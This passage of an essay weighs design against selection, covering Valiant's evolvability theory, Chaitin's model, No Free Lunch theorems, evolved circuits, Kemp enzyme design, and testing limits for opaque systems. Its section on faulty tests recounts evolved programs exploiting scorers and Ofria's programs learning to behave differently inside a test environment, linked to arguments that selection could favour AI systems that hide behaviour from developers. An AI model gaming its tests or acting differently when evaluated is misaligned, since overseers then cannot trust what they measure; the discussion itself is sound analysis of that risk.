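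A defender of the argument answered by citing the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, despite inspections and two earlier disasters involving the same family of planes. That accident shows that control sometimes fails where nobody thought to look, but not that such failures must build up until the whole system is unsafe. The long improvement in aviation safety is evidence that people can learn from such failures. A better reply for Ellen's side is that an aircraft doesn't continually rewrite its own design. Engineers can study a fixed system, but a system that keeps learning may change faster than anyone can check it.

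The other gap in the argument is how quickly selection would act. Ellen says that properly calculating the rate is beyond him, and that two other people planned to work through some of the reasoning at a workshop but got distracted. He supports his estimate by extrapolating the past growth in technology's energy use, which would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. Any technology whose energy use kept growing at that rate would cause the same problem, so the extrapolation doesn't show how quickly selection would change an AI system's parts.

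The argument also has a limited scope. Ellen doesn't expect fully autonomous AI within the next few years, and he cites an argument that companies may never build it because human workers are cheaper and more adaptable. Developers could keep selection from acting on today's models by storing a trusted copy and restoring it whenever something changes, which removes the inherited variation that selection needs. Ellen excludes such systems because they don't keep learning. If he is right about the rest, designers must choose between a system that can adapt by itself and one that they can keep as they made it.

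### Using selection and being subject to it

A developer can be very good at using selection and still be subject to it. The team in the earlier example that trained twenty networks controlled which runs reproduced and could end the process at any time, but it could not control whether customers preferred a rival's less careful model. A team that could design models without any trial and error would no longer need selection as a tool, but its business would still be subject to it.

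Whether developers can avoid unwanted selection therefore depends less on their search method than on who controls copying and what makes one system more successful than another. Developers control part of this when they decide which models to release. The rest depends on users, competitors and governments, so even a perfect design method would not determine it.

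## What mathematics shows about designers, learners and evolving populations

A perfect design method would have to reach everything that natural selection can reach. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant studied part of this question mathematically by asking which biological mechanisms can evolve in a realistic population within a realistic time. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) treats evolution as a restricted kind of learning that depends only on how well each variant does on average, rather than on results in individual cases.

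### Evolution as learning from scores

Suppose a cell can make a certain protein or not, and the better choice depends on $n$ conditions, such as which other proteins are present. Each condition is either on (+1) or off (−1). The ideal function $f$ gives the best choice for every combination of conditions, and the cell follows some other rule $r$. It gains a point whenever $r$ agrees with $f$ and loses a point whenever they differ. If the combination $x$ occurs with probability $D(x)$, the rule's average score is

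$$\text{Perf}_f(r) = \sum_x f(x)\,r(x)\,D(x).$$

A rule that is always right scores 1, and a rule that is right half the time scores 0. Each generation then goes as follows:

1. Mutation produces a limited number of variants of the current rule.
2. Each variant meets a sample of conditions and receives an average score.
3. If some variants beat the current rule by a set margin, one of them replaces it.
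4. If none does, the next rule is one that scores about the same, which may be the old one.

Valiant calls a class of ideal functions evolvable if, from any starting rule, this procedure reliably gets as close as desired to any function in the class with feasible resources. Resources are feasible if the number of variants, experiences and generations grows like a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$, rather than like $2^n$. With 50 conditions, $n^2$ is 2,500 and $2^n$ is more than a quadrillion.

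Some useful rules pass this test. Suppose the cell should make the protein only when conditions 1, 2 and 3 are all on, and every combination of conditions is equally common. A cell that always makes the protein is wrong 7/8 of the time. If a mutation adds the irrelevant requirement that condition 4 be on, the cell makes the protein less often and its error falls to 1/2. Adding conditions 1, 2 and 3 in turn reduces the error to 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and then dropping condition 4 reduces it to zero. The score improves at every step. Valiant proves that every rule requiring a given set of conditions to all be on is evolvable when combinations are equally common.

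A learner can imitate the whole procedure if it receives examples that each pair a combination of conditions with the right choice. It generates the same mutations, scores them using the examples and keeps the same winners. Whatever is evolvable in Valiant's sense is therefore also learnable. This proves a version of Tyler's premise that an intelligent designer can run a selection process.

To imitate a population, the learner needs as many experiences as the population had, which can be a very large number. In Valiant's proof for the rules above, a sufficient number of experiences grows as $(n/\varepsilon)^6$, where $n$ is the number of conditions and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. With ten conditions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is a trillion experiences, before any constant factors. The learner may need far fewer, because the proof only shows that this many are enough. But a designer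 who wanted to match what bacteria have acquired by selection might still need data from as many experiences as the bacteria had.

### A rule that scores cannot find

Some learnable rules are not evolvable. Imagine a panel with three switches and a lamp that lights when an odd number of the switches in some hidden group are on. Computer scientists call this a parity rule. There are eight possible groups, counting the empty one. Suppose the real group is switches 1 and 3, and compare it with two wrong guesses (1 means on or lit):

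| Switches 1, 2, 3 | Real group: 1 and 3 | Guess: 1 only | Guess: 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every guess based on one of the seven wrong groups agrees with the real rule on exactly four of the eight inputs, so it scores 0. A group with both of the right switches and one wrong one therefore scores no better than an empty group. In the hard maze, following the score took the search in the wrong direction, but here the score gives no direction, so a population can find the answer only by chance.

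A learner who sees individual cases can solve the problem from three of them, provided that the records contain no errors and no case follows from the other two. Let $a_1$ be 1 if switch 1 is in the group and 0 if it isn't, and likewise for $a_2$ and $a_3$. Suppose the lamp lights with switches 1 and 2 on, lights with 2 and 3 on, and stays dark with all three on. In arithmetic that distinguishes only odd from even,

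$$a_1 + a_2 = 1, \qquad a_2 + a_3 = 1, \qquad a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 0.$$

Comparing the first equation with the last gives $a_3 = 1$. Then $a_2 = 0$ and $a_1 = 1$, so the group is switches 1 and 3.

With three switches, there are only eight groups to try. With 50, there are more than a quadrillion, but the learner still needs only 50 independent cases. A cleverer way of representing rules doesn't help the population, because the squares of any rule's scores against all possible parity rules add up to 1. A rule can therefore score 0.1 or more against at most 100 of them. Valiant concludes, from an earlier result by Michael Kearns, that evolving an arbitrary parity rule takes either an exponentially large population or exponentially many generations.

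Parity rules are also hard to identify for a learner who sees slightly more than a score. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, studies a learner who can obtain statistics about the examples but not the examples themselves. The learner could ask, for instance, how often the lamp is lit when switch 2 is on, but would still need exponentially many questions to identify a parity rule. Gradient descent also works from averages over examples, so large hidden parities should be hard for it too.

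The learner's success also depends on accurate records, because a single error can make the solution wrong. If each of 50 records has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is about 0.5 percent. Nobody knows a fast way to learn large parity rules from noisy examples.

Valiant accepts that parity rules look biologically unnatural, and says his theory predicts this. So the example proves that learning can do more than selection, but it doesn't show how often the difference matters for anything an organism needs. Engineers do use parity to detect errors in stored data.

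### What the designer gains by seeing more

Vitaly Feldman's main theorem, from 2008, suggests that a learner's advantage over an evolving population comes from information rather than intelligence. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) recounts his proof that evolvability is equivalent to learning from correlational statistical queries. In such a query, which *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* calls a performance query, the learner proposes a rule and receives an estimate of how well it agrees with the target on average. The learner may use any efficient algorithm to choose its queries, but an evolving population can also reach whatever it learns this way. If designers see only scores, better reasoning may save them time, but it doesn't let them learn any class of rules that selection can't reach with feasible resources.

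However, the equivalence is a less direct comparison of selection with design than it seems. Valiant allows mutation to be any efficient randomized program, so the way a population mutates can have a learner's methods built into it. Campbell's followers would ask where such well-informed variation came from. The theorem doesn't address that, and it can't show that blind variation is as good as informed variation.

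Changing the model's details matters less than one might expect. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* reports that the equivalence still holds when the target drifts during the search. Feldman also found a large family of evolution algorithms that use a different performance measure, and took this as evidence that evolvability is more versatile than people had reason to suspect.

The survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) covers a theorem by Varun Kanade, who added sexual recombination to Valiant's model and proved that it can greatly reduce the number of generations in some cases, though the population has to be larger. Separate lines of descent can acquire different parts of a solution at the same time, and mating then brings the parts together. Selection still acts only on the offspring's average scores, so a learner can imitate this process as well, and recombination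 puts nothing in the model out of a designer's reach.

Nearly all of these results come from proofs rather than experiments. Fidalgo and Ye (2025) described the theory as largely untested in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, for which they built a genetic algorithm to test it on six classes of logical rule.

### Programs that name larger and larger numbers

Valiant's theory only sorts problems into feasible and infeasible ones, so it can't show how much time foresight saves. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin tried to measure this saving. *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (Chaitin, 2010) models an organism as a computer program that calculates a whole number, with a larger number meaning a fitter program. A mutated program replaces the original if it calculates a larger number. Chaitin later described the subject in the journal *Inference* as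 programming without a programmer.

The target for each stage is the largest number that any program of at most $N$ bits can produce. This grows faster than any formula a computer could evaluate, so there is no mechanical recipe for keeping up with it. Chaitin compares three ways of reaching a number of about that size:

| How the mutations arise | Mutations tried | For $N = 50$, ignoring constants |
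|---|---|---|
| Chaitin chooses them in the best order | about $N$ | 50 |
| At random, keeping each improvement | roughly $N^2$ | 2,500 |
| Exhaustive search, starting afresh each time | about $2^N$ | 1.1 quadrillion |

On these figures, keeping improvements cuts the number of trials by a factor of about 450 billion, and choosing the order cuts it by a further factor of 50. Most of the gain comes from keeping improvements, which selection does without foresight.

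The proof relies on a number called Ω, the probability that a program written by tossing coins will eventually stop. Anyone who knew the first $N$ binary digits of Ω could calculate a number of roughly the required size. The organisms in the proof store an estimate of Ω that is slightly too low, and mutation $k$ adds $1/2^k$ to it. If the new estimate is higher than Ω, the mutated program runs for ever and the old one survives.

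Suppose, for simplicity, that Ω were 0.7. Adding 1/2 works, but then adding 1/4 fails because the total, 0.75, is too high. Adding 1/8 instead gives 0.625, and adding 1/16 gives 0.6875. These four trials fix four binary digits, and in general $N$ trials in the right order fix $N$ digits. When mutations arise at random, mutation $k$ occurs about once in every $k$ trials, or slightly less often. Waiting for the first 50 in order then takes about $1 + 2 + \dots + 50 = 1{,}275$ trials, so the total grows roughly as $N^2$. Mutations that arrive out of order do no harm, and they will occur again later.

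Chaitin calls his fastest case "intelligent design", with himself as the designer. He knows that Ω is the number to approximate, he has already written the mutations, and he knows the best order to try them in. He still has to try each one because he doesn't know which will succeed. He adds that each trial can reveal only one digit, because the digits of Ω cannot be compressed, so even the ideal designer needs about $N$ trials. This fits Campbell's theory, since the designer uses his foresight only to choose what to test.

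All three searches also use an oracle, which neither engineers nor organisms have. It is an imaginary device that can determine whether any program will ever stop, which no computer can do in general. Chaitin thinks it acceptable to use the oracle to compare organisms, but questionable to use it to discard mutations that would never finish.

The constants matter too, because a mutation that takes $n$ bits to write has a probability of $2^{-n}$. If the instructions shared by all the useful mutations took 100 bits, each wait would be about $10^{30}$ times longer, and exhaustive search would be faster until $N$ was well over 100. The designer avoids that wait because he wrote the instructions himself. In an earlier version of the model, where mutations could change only a few neighbouring bits, Chaitin couldn't show that random evolution would do better than exhaustive search. He could once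 he allowed mutations that transform a whole program. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed* (2018) points out that his mutations aren't uniformly random.

Chaitin also shows only that random mutation needs at most about $N^2$ trials. He lists as an open problem whether it could match the designer's $N$, so he hasn't proved that the designer is faster. He calls the work, at best, a sketch of a direction a theory might take. It illustrates how blind variation could accumulate improvements quickly, but it is weak evidence about how much real designers gain from foresight.

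### No free lunch

Tyler's designer does at least as well as selection, less the cost of choosing and thinking, if he can tell which method suits the problem. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, prove a limit on what that ability could rest on. They define a problem $f$ as any assignment of scores to a finite set of candidates. A search method decides which candidate to test next in the light of the results so far. Let $d$ be a particular sequence of scores from $m$ tests, with no candidate tested twice. For any two methods $a_1$ and $a_2$,

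$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2).$$

Across all possible problems, every method is equally likely to produce any given sequence of scores, so no method does better on average than random search.

A small case shows why. Suppose a boatbuilder has three hull designs, A, B and C, each either sound or unsound, and can afford to test two. One method tests A and B, and the other tests A and C. There are eight possible problems, and a method succeeds if it finds at least one sound hull:

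| Problems | Test A and B | Test A and C |
|---|---|---|
| The four where A and B are alike | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| The four where A and B differ | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All eight | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

If boats A and B are nearly the same, they will probably both float or both sink, so it is better to test A and C. But this advantage depends on the fact that similar hulls tend to behave alike. Someone who knew nothing about how the three boats were related would have no reason to prefer either method.

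The theorem doesn't imply that all methods work equally well in practice. Most possible problems are patternless lists of scores, but the problems that people and organisms face usually have some pattern. Wolpert and Macready say that a method's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it is likely to meet. In *No Free Lunch*, Strauss and Balasubramanian complain that the theorems are widely misunderstood, and suspect that many papers would never appear if their authors had to explain how they got around the theorems.

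Choosing among methods by looking at their results so far is itself a search method, so the theorem applies to Tyler's designer as well. Over all possible problems, the designer gains nothing from choosing, and the thinking still takes effort. Wolpert and Macready also point out that a method's past success on a problem gives no reason, without further assumptions, to expect it to keep succeeding. Tyler's unstated premise therefore holds only if designers know something true about the problems that actually arise. Natural selection depends on structure in the same way. It can build an eye gradually only because small changes to an eye tend to have small effects. The theorem doesn't settle the dispute, since each side can claim that its method fits the real world better.

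Wolpert and Macready's analysis leaves out what Yudkowsky considers one of an engineer's main advantages, the ability to test parts separately. They assume that a search method learns only the score of each complete candidate, and they exclude techniques that use the scores of partial solutions. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover an engineer who tests a heart separately from the animal. They also count only the number of tests, so a method that takes a year to choose each candidate ranks equally with one that takes a second.

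### Where the targets come from

Each of these models specifies what counts as better before the search begins, through Valiant's ideal function, the size of Chaitin's numbers, or Wolpert and Macready's scores. The measure can still change. Valiant's target can drift, and Wolpert and Macready prove a similar theorem for scores that change between tests. In Chaitin's model the search can also continue forever, since there is always a larger number to name. But endless improvement does not have to produce endless variety. Chaitin follows one organism and one quantity, and says it is impossible to prove in this model that the organism's structure will become richer. He needed a second model, with a weaker programming language, to show that random mutation would produce programs with more and more levels of nesting.

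For problems with a defined measure, the mathematics supports the view that design can match selection. Valiant's theorem is the best support for this view because it covers every evolvable class and doesn't depend on an oracle. The theorem doesn't show that designers can do without trials, or that they can match selection with few resources.

Natural evolution as a whole had no single ideal function. Valiant suggests that it proceeds by "evolvable target pursuit", a series of stages in which the environment and the results of earlier stages happen to bring a new target within reach. For example, a cell that senses two conditions might first evolve a response to "at least one is on", and later, for some unrelated benefit, a response to "both are on". The parity rule for the two conditions is then only one step away, because it amounts to the first response without the second. Longer parity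 rules could arise in the same way if every intermediate rule were useful when it appeared. These intermediate rules are stepping stones in Lehman and Stanley's sense. When all combinations of conditions are equally common, any rule that ignores at least one of the conditions in the final parity rule scores 0 against it. Someone who scored cells on a long parity rule would therefore see no progress until a cell's rule took all of its conditions into account.

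Valiant thinks living things may be modular because they had to be built in small, separately useful pieces. A more powerful learner doesn't have to build this way. His explanation would fit the experiment in which a network trained by gradient descent directly on the finished Picbreeder skull reproduced the image but had a tangled structure, though a comparison of a few images can't confirm it.

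A learner can imitate every stage of target pursuit once somebody has specified the target. Gradient descent, for example, could draw the skull only after Picbreeder's visitors had found it. The theory doesn't explain how the series of targets arises, beyond attributing it to a fortunate combination of circumstances. Valiant conjectures that any power biological evolution may have beyond his model is still within what is learnable. But "learnable" is also defined relative to a target that the examples illustrate, so proving the conjecture wouldn't settle whether a learner could find targets that nobody had given it.

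## Whether selection finds solutions that designers cannot understand or reproduce

Designers may know what they want a system to do without knowing how to build it. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson argued in MIT Technology Review's *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006) that design and evolution are two ways to build a very complex system, such as an AI more intelligent than people, and that they lead in different directions. Engineers understand the parts of a system they design, so they can predict its behaviour and reuse the parts elsewhere. But designed systems break easily, and Jurvetson thought they had solved only simple problems so far. Evolution produces robust and much more complex systems, but they have what he calls "subsystem inscrutability", meaning that people can know exactly how they evolved a system without knowing how it works inside.

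Jurvetson's example is a program for sorting numbers that the computer scientist Danny Hillis evolved. It sorted well, but its code was mysterious. Jurvetson thinks taking it apart would have taught Hillis little about evolved programs in general, and he cites Stephen Wolfram's theory that the only way to learn the result of some processes is to run every step. Engineers who can't tell where one part of a system ends and the next begins can't improve the parts by design or move them into another system, so if they started with evolution, they have to continue with it.

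Wolfram's theory, though, is about predicting what a process will produce, which is a different task from understanding the finished product. Nobody could have predicted the heart from the first cells, but physiologists know how it pumps. Whether selection reaches solutions that design cannot depends on what people find when they examine the things they have evolved.

### Orgel's second rule

The chemist Leslie Orgel is remembered for a saying known as his second rule: "Evolution is cleverer than you are." Taken literally it is false, since selection has no intelligence. A more exact version compares two sets of solutions. Let $q(x)$ measure how well a solution $x$ does some task, let $S$ contain the solutions that selection reaches with given resources, and let $D$ contain those that designers would propose with the same resources. The rule then claims that

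$$\max_{x \in S} q(x) > \max_{x \in D} q(x).$$

This leaves open whether designers can explain the winner once they see it, or make another without selection. $D$ also changes, because designers who work out why the winner succeeds can propose it next time, along with variations of their own. Orgel's rule could hold whenever designers face a new problem, yet no longer hold for the same problem a few years later. Jurvetson needs the stronger claim that the winners stay out of reach even after people have studied them.

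### Circuits that used their surroundings

Around 2000, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal. How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* recounts that their software tried random connections between transistors, kept the arrangements whose output came closest to a steady rhythm, and altered those. After many generations the output was a clean wave, but Bird and Layzell could find no oscillator in the circuit. It had evolved into a radio receiver. The circuit board's metal tracks acted as an antenna, picking up faint radio waves from the clocks of other computers in the room, and the transistors amplified the signal.

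No designer would have proposed this, but the output was only about as good as an ordinary oscillator's, so by the inequality above, selection tied with design. After some investigation, the two researchers also worked out how the circuit operated. It was a poor oscillator in respects they had not scored, since it would presumably have stopped producing a signal if somebody had switched off the other computers.

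Adrian Thompson, also at Sussex, had earlier evolved a circuit that told two tones apart, using a hundred cells of a chip that software could rewire. It worked after thousands of generations. Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit did worse when Thompson disabled them. It also depended on the particular chip and on the temperature. Engineers normally use each cell only as an on-off switch, ignoring whatever else the silicon could do, so that a design will work on every chip of the same type. Thompson's procedure didn't restrict cells in this way, and it tested every circuit on the same chip, so a circuit could rely on that chip's quirks without scoring worse.

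These circuits reverse Jurvetson's contrast between fragile designs and robust evolved systems. A longer version of his essay, *The Dichotomy of Design and Evolution* (Jurvetson, 2007), allows for them with the qualification that an evolved system adapts well "within its accustomed environment". Animals are robust because their ancestors faced a great many conditions, while a circuit evolved in one room is robust only in that room.

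Engineers can also fully understand and reproduce some evolved devices. NASA's three small ST5 satellites, launched in 2006, carried antennas shaped by an evolutionary algorithm. The antennas look like bent paper clips, and an engineer would be unlikely to draw one. But once engineers have the shape, they can use ordinary physics to calculate how it will radiate, and they can bend another wire to match. The antenna still fits Orgel's rule, which requires only that a solution be hard to think of.

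### When the test rewards the wrong thing

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 accounts from researchers surprised by the programs and creatures they had evolved. Many of the surprises came from faulty tests. In 1994 Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average speed over ten seconds, hoping they would evolve legs or a snake-like motion. Instead, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. In another project, an evolutionary algorithm was used to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. The "repaired" program always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted. Another test scored programs by how closely their output matched a set of stored files. One candidate deleted the files, and with nothing left to compare, the test gave perfect scores to it and to other candidates.

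An earlier study, using a different optimisation method, had identified certain lens designs as probably the best. One evolved lens system outperformed them by a factor of two. It met every written requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Orgel's rule therefore holds here only if $q$ is the written score, not what people wanted from the lens.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake planes landing on an aircraft carrier, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and the simulator recorded it as zero. Unlike Bird and Layzell's evolved radio, which used a fact about the world that its makers had overlooked, Feldt's solutions depended on a mistake in his simulator. Tyler expects engineers to test more and more designs in simulation because it takes fewer resources, but they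 will then also be selecting designs that exploit the simulator's errors.

In nearly all these cases the researchers understood the solution as soon as they looked at it, and most of them fixed the test. Sims, for example, let each creature settle before measuring its speed. So the stories are evidence that people are bad at foreseeing what a test permits, and much weaker evidence that they can't understand what selection produces. We also can't infer much from them about how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues picked the best from more than 90 submissions. They think a mismatch between what researchers select for and what they intend is probably the most common kind of surprise in the field.

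Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to block every mutation that made them copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system and measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment. Speeds levelled off, then started to rise again. The test always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria changed the test to use inputs as random as those in the main environment. Programs then appeared that performed the speed-enhancing tasks only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and afterwards half of its kind would copy faster. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds down each line of descent.

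Boudry and Friederich object that an AI system would hide selfish aims from its developers only if it already had such aims. Ofria's programs had no aims, yet behaviour that defeated the test spread among them because the test removed programs that lacked it. This favours Hendrycks's description of the danger, at least where the same test runs many times on a population that keeps changing.

### One reaction, by design and by selection

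Enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, allow a closer comparison because people have both designed and evolved them for the same reaction, the Kemp elimination. In this reaction, a base removes a proton from a small molecule and a ring in the molecule opens. Living things do not use the reaction, so, as *De novo active sites for resurrected Precambrian enzymes* points out, no enzyme is likely to have evolved for it. This means that designers had no natural enzyme to copy, but also that the comparison is with laboratory selection, where people pick the parents, and not with natural selection.

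Chemists rate an enzyme by its catalytic efficiency, $k_{cat}/K_M$. Here $k_{cat}$ is the number of molecules that one enzyme molecule converts per second when it has all it can handle, and $K_M$ is the concentration of starting material at which it works at half that speed. When the starting material is scarce, with a concentration $[S]$ well below $K_M$,

$$\text{conversions per second} \approx \frac{k_{cat}}{K_M}\,[S].$$

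When the substrate concentration is a millionth of a mole per litre, an enzyme with an efficiency of 100 M⁻¹ s⁻¹ converts one molecule every 2.8 hours. An enzyme with an efficiency of 100,000 M⁻¹ s⁻¹, roughly the median for natural enzymes, converts one every ten seconds.

*De novo enzyme design by customizing minimal TIM barrels* (Smith, 2026) describes how Röthlisberger and colleagues designed the first such enzymes in 2008. They calculated the best arrangement of chemical groups around the molecule as the proton leaves. A program searched known protein structures for places that could hold those groups in position, then chose the surrounding amino acids to fit. Eight of the 59 designs they tested worked, and the best had an efficiency of about 160.

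Other researchers then improved the designs by laboratory evolution, which means mutating the gene at random, measuring the mutants and breeding from the best. *Recent advances in rational approaches for enzyme engineering* reports that one design, KE07, improved from 12 to 2,600. KE59, the best of the 2008 designs, improved far more, though researchers first added mutations to stabilise it. *Use of an Improved Matching Algorithm to Select Scaffolds for Enzyme Design* reports a similar history for a later design, HG3.

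| Enzyme | How people made it | Efficiency (M⁻¹ s⁻¹) |
|---|---|---|
| KE59 (2008) | Computational design | 163 |
| KE59, improved | Stabilising mutations and 16 rounds of laboratory evolution | up to 600,000 |
| HG3 (2012) | Computational design | 430 |
| HG3.17 | 17 rounds of laboratory evolution | 230,000 |
| Des27.7 (2025) | Computational design and redesign | 12,700 |
| Des27.7 with one more change | The same | 123,000 |
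| KempTIM1 (2026) | Computational design on an artificial protein | 21,000 |
| KempTIM4b (2026) | Computational redesign of a sister enzyme | 32,000 |

The early designs weren't precise enough. According to Smith, moving a chemical group by one ångström, about the width of an atom, can cut activity ten-thousandfold. The programs of the time held the protein's backbone rigid and chose each side chain from a limited list of shapes, so they couldn't position chemical groups that precisely. Laboratory evolution avoids this problem because it tests real proteins. Smith also cites a comparison of designed proteins with random libraries made from the same mix of amino acids. Design raised the share of active enzymes from under 1 percent to 50 percent, but the random libraries reached similar efficiencies and sometimes contained the best enzyme.

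However, the solution that selection found was familiar to the designers, since HG3.17's active site resembles the ideal one they had been aiming for and their software had failed to find. Broom, Rakotoharisoa and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble-based enzyme design can recapitulate the effects of laboratory directed evolution*, followed HG3 through its evolution and found that the catalytic groups became more rigid and better arranged in advance for the reaction. They put HG3's starting efficiency at 146, not 430, which would make the gain from evolution even larger. They also developed a computational method for designing enzymes that could reproduce such effects.

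In *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes* (2025), Listov, Vos and colleagues designed enzymes without laboratory evolution. Their software generated and filtered millions of candidates, and they tested 73. Three worked, the best with an efficiency of only 210. The software then redesigned the active sites of the top two, and the team tested 18 of the new versions. Seven changes raised the efficiency of one enzyme, Des27, from 130 to 12,700.

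The last step contradicted what designers of these enzymes had assumed for two decades, that the active site needed an amino acid with a flat ring to hold the molecule. Listov and colleagues had required one in every design. When they replaced it with leucine, which has no ring, efficiency rose tenfold to 123,000. Their calculations had rated leucine and another substitute, methionine, about equal to the original, so they learned that leucine was much better only by testing it.

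This is a strong result for design, but the work done "without laboratory evolution" still used selection. Reaching the final enzyme took three rounds of testing, covering 93 proteins in total, with the better ones serving as parents for the next round. This fits Campbell's account of variation and selection, although the variation was far better informed than random mutation and most of the rejection happened in a computer.

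Design also has not caught up with the best results of laboratory evolution. The new enzyme is about a fifth as efficient as the improved KE59. At full speed it converts 30 molecules per second, which is better than the median of about 10 for natural enzymes, but the evolved enzyme HG3.17 converts 700.

### What the designs owe to evolved proteins

Listov and colleagues built on what natural selection had made. They cut five natural proteins from one family into segments and recombined these into 2,500 backbones, much as sex recombines genes. To stabilise the backbones, they used related natural proteins to judge which amino acids suit each position, and limited many of the changes to those. They lifted this restriction when they redesigned the active site. The finished active site's efficiency fell from 12,700 to 2,900 when they put it on a backbone without the stabilising changes.

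Natural sequences carry information even about an enzyme for a reaction that nature doesn't use. *Harnessing generative AI to decode enzyme catalysis and evolution for enhanced engineering* describes a statistical model that researchers trained on relatives of the natural protein that supplied one Kemp enzyme's frame. None of these relatives performs the Kemp reaction, but the model's scores correlated with the stability of the enzyme's mutants, with an absolute correlation of 0.77.

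Newer work borrows less from nature. Many natural enzymes have a barrel-shaped structure called a TIM barrel. Designers had tried for more than 25 years to build one before Huang, Feldmeier and colleagues (2015) succeeded using geometrical and chemical principles, in *De novo design of a four-fold symmetric TIM-barrel protein with atomic-level accuracy*. Their barrel held its shape but catalysed nothing. In *Customizing the structure of minimal TIM barrels*, Beck, Smith and colleagues (2026) added lids to two such artificial barrels to create active sites. Four of nine designs worked, and the best reached 21,000. They also redesigned a much weaker design, using the kind of method that Broom's team had tested against laboratory evolution, and raised it from 19 to 32,000.

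The team measured the figure of 21,000 in strongly alkaline solution, at pH 10, a condition that Smith's thesis states but the published abstract omits. Serum albumin, a blood protein that happens to catalyse the reaction, for example, works about a thousand times faster at pH 10 than in neutral solution. The result is impressive for a protein that began with no activity, but the difference in pH makes its rank among the others in the table uncertain.

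Even an artificial barrel copies a shape that designers first saw in nature. The software that checks new designs, such as the structure predictor AlphaFold2, learned from databases of mostly natural proteins. So did the program that Lauko and colleagues (2025) used in *Computational design of serine hydrolases* to design enzymes for a different reaction, splitting esters. Those enzymes reached efficiencies of up to 220,000, and they include five overall shapes unlike those of the natural enzymes that use the same chemistry. Tools that had learned from evolved proteins could therefore produce forms that evolution had apparently not used for that purpose.

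Someone on Tyler's side can say that design closed most of a thousandfold gap in 17 years, and that it doesn't matter how the designers learned to do it. Campbell's followers can reply that they learned it from what selection had produced. Both are right about the enzymes, because a designer can need the record of past selection without needing selection to continue, like the engineer with the table of steel strengths. This dependence becomes a practical limit only where the record is thin. *Bridging Algorithms and Biocatalysis*, a 2026 review, finds that design works best for enzymes that researchers have already characterised very well, often by evolving them, and that newly designed enzymes still tend to be less efficient than natural ones. AI developers have no similar collection of evolved minds to take apart, though they do have an enormous amount of text that evolved minds have written.

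The Kemp elimination is also an easy case because it has only one step. *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding* extends the result to two more complicated reactions, where its designed enzymes rival laboratory-evolved ones. Beyond enzymes, the evidence is scattered. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) proposed to compare the two on more than thirty tasks, from flying to liver function, but still lists no results.

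Protein engineers use both of Jurvetson's paths. Ai, Arnold and colleagues (2026), in *Protein engineering*, count laboratory evolution and design from scratch among the main methods of their field. Li, Zhang and colleagues use both on the same enzymes in an October 2026 preprint, *Design-Evolution Synergy Enables New-to-Nature Enzyme Chemistry*. They design a new protein around the chemical groups they need, redesign it by computer and then evolve it in the laboratory to carry out a reaction that natural enzymes do not. Jurvetson expected the two approaches to be hard to combine because people cannot redesign something they do not understand. With enzymes, however, people can determine the structure of an evolved product to within a fraction of an ångström and then go back to designing.

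### What an unreadable solution costs

Large neural networks are harder to understand than enzymes. Jurvetson's longer essay groups them with evolved systems because people who train a network know the training procedure but may not know how the result works. He also predicted that people would not take the time to reverse-engineer each version if they could just let the improvement process continue. Hendrycks's account of developers giving up understanding for performance fits that prediction.

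So designers have adopted a process even though they can't understand its results. AI developers have also found a way around the problem Jurvetson raised about reuse. They rarely move part of one network into another, but they can copy the whole network and train it further for a new job without knowing where the parts are.

Designers who can't explain why a solution works can still use selection as a tool and copy its results, but they can't do without the search, because they have to repeat it whenever they need a different solution. Designers of Kemp enzymes got further because they could see what evolution had changed and build what they learned into their software. The two networks that drew the same skull suggest another risk, that a copy may match the original on everything people test and still be organised differently inside.

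The other cost falls on testing. An engineer who understands a bridge can work out what it will do under a load that nobody has tried. With an unreadable system, people know only what they have tested. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate $p$ that remains plausible, at the usual 95 percent level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

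A thousand successes are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent, and showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million successful tests. These limits hold only if the tests resemble the conditions of use and the system, unlike Ofria's programs, doesn't respond to the test itself. Thompson's circuit could have passed three million tests on the chip where it evolved, at the same room temperature, and still failed on another chip.

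## What selection adds when it is built into AI research

Thompson's program altered his circuits at random, and most random changes do harm. A language model trained on a lot of code can propose changes that are much more likely to work. Some researchers therefore build evolutionary algorithms in which a language model writes each new variant and a program tests it to determine whether it can become a parent. These systems allow a fairly direct test of what selection adds to design, because researchers can keep the model and remove the selection.

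### How AlphaEvolve works

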